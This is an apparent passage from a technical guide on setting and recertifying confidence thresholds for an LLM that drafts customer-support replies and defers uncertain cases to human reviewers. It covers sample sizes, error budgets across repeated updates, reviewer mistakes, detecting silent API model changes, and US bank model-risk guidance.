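To replace the interim threshold, staff mark the new version's drafts for 500 randomly chosen incoming tickets. About half of these drafts score below 0.98 and would go to staff anyway, so the sample adds only about 250 reviews. Each day at the interim threshold adds 3,500 reviews, so the company has good reason to collect the sample quickly.

Suppose staff find 70 errors among the 500 drafts:

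| Threshold | Drafts at or above it | Wrong | Error rate | 95% upper bound | Reviews per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 250 | 10 | 4.0% | 6.7% | 5,000 |
| 0.95 | 350 | 20 | 5.7% | 8.2% | 3,000 |
| 0.90 | 460 | 50 | 10.9% | 13.6% | 800 |

The company should first check whether higher confidence scores go with fewer errors. In this case they do, so moving the threshold can help. The error rate is 4% for scores above 0.98, 10% between 0.95 and 0.98, 27% between 0.90 and 0.95, and 50% below 0.90. If every band had an error rate near 14%, the company would need another score or another model.

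It could also train the model to rank its answers better. *I Know What I Don't Know* (Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned small models to be confident in answers they got right and to spread their probability evenly over the options when they were wrong. This improved their decisions about what to pass to a larger model. A training setting controls how strongly confident mistakes are discouraged, and the paper describes a trade-off with the small model's own performance. The result is a new model, so the company would have to repeat the whole procedure.

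In the example, the ranking is good enough to continue. Testing from the strictest threshold to the loosest, the company certifies 0.98 and 0.95 but stops at 0.90. The new threshold of 0.95 gives 70% coverage and 3,000 reviews a day, twice as many as before the update. The company now knows how many reviews the new version requires and can compare it with other models.

Resetting thresholds with a much smaller sample is risky. Saeed and colleagues did so with 160 labelled cases per task after several rounds of fine-tuning, with a target of at most 10% wrong answers. The larger model then handled 67% of customers' requests, with 3.5% wrong. It handled only 7.3% of the finance tweets, and 27% of those answers were wrong. The 27% is based on just 22 answers, but the smaller model also missed the target on the original tasks, where it handled 64.5% of cases with 11.6% wrong.

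Once the new threshold is in use, the company resumes its random audits of released replies. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a system that adjusts its thresholds automatically, using the correct answers human experts give on deferred cases. A company with such a system would still need the audits, because this feedback covers only deferred cases.

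### Approving one update after another

If the company uses a test often enough, a bad update will eventually pass, even if the test is sound. If each of twelve monthly updates is bad and has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%.

Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, solve this by dividing one error budget among all future updates. If $\delta$ is the total chance of ever approving a bad version, update number $r$ gets

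$$\delta_r=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2r^2}.$$

These shares add up to $\delta$ however many updates follow. With a total of 5%, the first update gets 3.0% and the twelfth gets 0.02%, so the smallest sample that can certify a 10% error rate grows from 34 error-free cases to 81. The result in the example, 20 errors in 350 replies, would pass at the first update but not at the twelfth.

Each update also needs fresh test cases. Sun and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a system copies a reliable system's decisions on every stored test case but makes errors on all new data. A company that keeps adjusting its prompt until the results on its 1,000 stored tickets look good could end up with a system that does well on those tickets but worse on new ones. It should use the stored tickets to find changes and new tickets to certify thresholds.

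Sun and colleagues tested their method on AI agents that run statistical tests, such as whether two drug products are equivalent. Over ten rounds, a language model proposed updates to each agent. The target false positive rate was 5%. Without validation, the rate reached 9.8% in one application and 18.3% in the other. With validation, it stayed at or below 4.5%, and the agents still gained most of the improvement available from valid updates. The researchers could simulate as many test cases as they needed, whereas the company has to pay people to label tickets.

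### When reviewers make mistakes

So far, the procedure has assumed that every deferred ticket gets a right answer. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule when the second decision-maker can also be wrong. Let $\eta_1(x)$ be the model's chance of being right on case $x$, $\eta_2(x)$ the reviewer's chance, and $c$ the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of an error. The rule is to defer when

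$$\eta_2(x)-\eta_1(x)>c.$$

Deferring replaces the model's chance of error with the reviewer's, so it is worthwhile only if the expected reduction in errors saves more than the review costs. With a review cost of 2 and an error cost of 20, $c$ is 0.1. If reviewers are always right, the threshold is the usual 0.90. If they are right 95% of the time, it falls to 0.85. If the company launches a product that reviewers barely know, and they are right on only 80% of tickets about it, the threshold for those tickets falls to 0.70.

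If reviewers are equally accurate on every case, their mistakes affect only where the threshold should be set, but if their accuracy varies from case to case, no single threshold on the model's confidence is ideal. Suppose a password ticket and a new-product ticket both have a calibrated score of 0.75. Review raises the chance of a right answer by 20 points on the first and by only 5 on the second, which is too little to justify a review, so the company should defer only the first. The reply to the second still has a 25% chance of being wrong, and training staff on the new product would help more than either deferring or releasing it.

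A target for released replies doesn't count reviewers' mistakes. The next table applies two levels of reviewer accuracy to the company's 10,000 tickets, assuming reviewers are equally accurate on every deferred ticket.

| Threshold | Wrong replies from the model | Reviews | All errors, reviewers 95% right | All errors, reviewers 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 200 | 5,000 | 450 | 1,200 |
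| 0.95 | 400 | 3,000 | 550 | 1,000 |
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,040 | 1,160 |

The strictest threshold produces the fewest errors when reviewers are good but the most when they are weaker, because 2,000 tickets that the model gets 90% right then go to people who get 80% right. The company should therefore have senior staff re-mark a random sample of reviewed tickets from each customer group, especially after the cases change.

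Jitkrittum and colleagues tested their theory on image classifiers, with a second network in place of a reviewer. When the second network had been trained on every dog photograph in the training data but few other images, deferring whenever the first network's confidence was low sent the second many images it couldn't classify. Deferral worked better when a small additional model estimated which network would be right. The appendix to *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* shows that the first network's uncertainty was consistently too high as an estimate of how often the second would correct an error.

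Learned rules can also fail when the cases change. In one of these experiments, the additional model fitted its training data well but failed on new images. Wundram and Baumgartner found that two methods that learn when to defer performed worse on noisy images than several rules based on an uncertainty threshold. One of the learned methods mostly deferred images of glaucoma, whether or not it was likely to misclassify them. For the company, measuring reviewers' accuracy by group is a safer first step than training another model to predict it.

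### When the model changes without notice

A company that accesses its model over the internet may not know when the model has been updated. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 without any change to its interface, including one that misrouted up to 16% of requests.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes in 189 hosted models from ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each model the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave to the first token of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared the average over 24 requests with the average over the next 24. They found 37 suspected changes in 29 models, and 34 of those changes were in models whose weights are public. They found none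 in the 19 OpenAI models they tracked.

No provider confirmed a specific change, although one said that it makes changes regularly. In controlled tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it struggled with small LoRA updates. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1 prices. The method needs probabilities from the model, and only 23% of the hosted models that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, return them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method that needs only the model's text and costs a thirtieth as much as alternatives.

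These checks can detect a change, but they can't show whether the company's threshold still works. Rerunning a few hundred stored tickets each day would show whether decisions to release or defer have changed too. If they have, the company should switch to its interim threshold and collect new labels.

### What official guidance asks for

US bank regulators' guidance on managing model risk leaves out many of the systems discussed here. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models. It would therefore cover a large bank's conventional fraud classifier but not a language model that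 answers the bank's customers.

Even where it applies, the guidance is not binding. regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three issuing agencies, as saying "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". Banks that use language models therefore have to decide for themselves when an update suspends a threshold and what evidence restores it.
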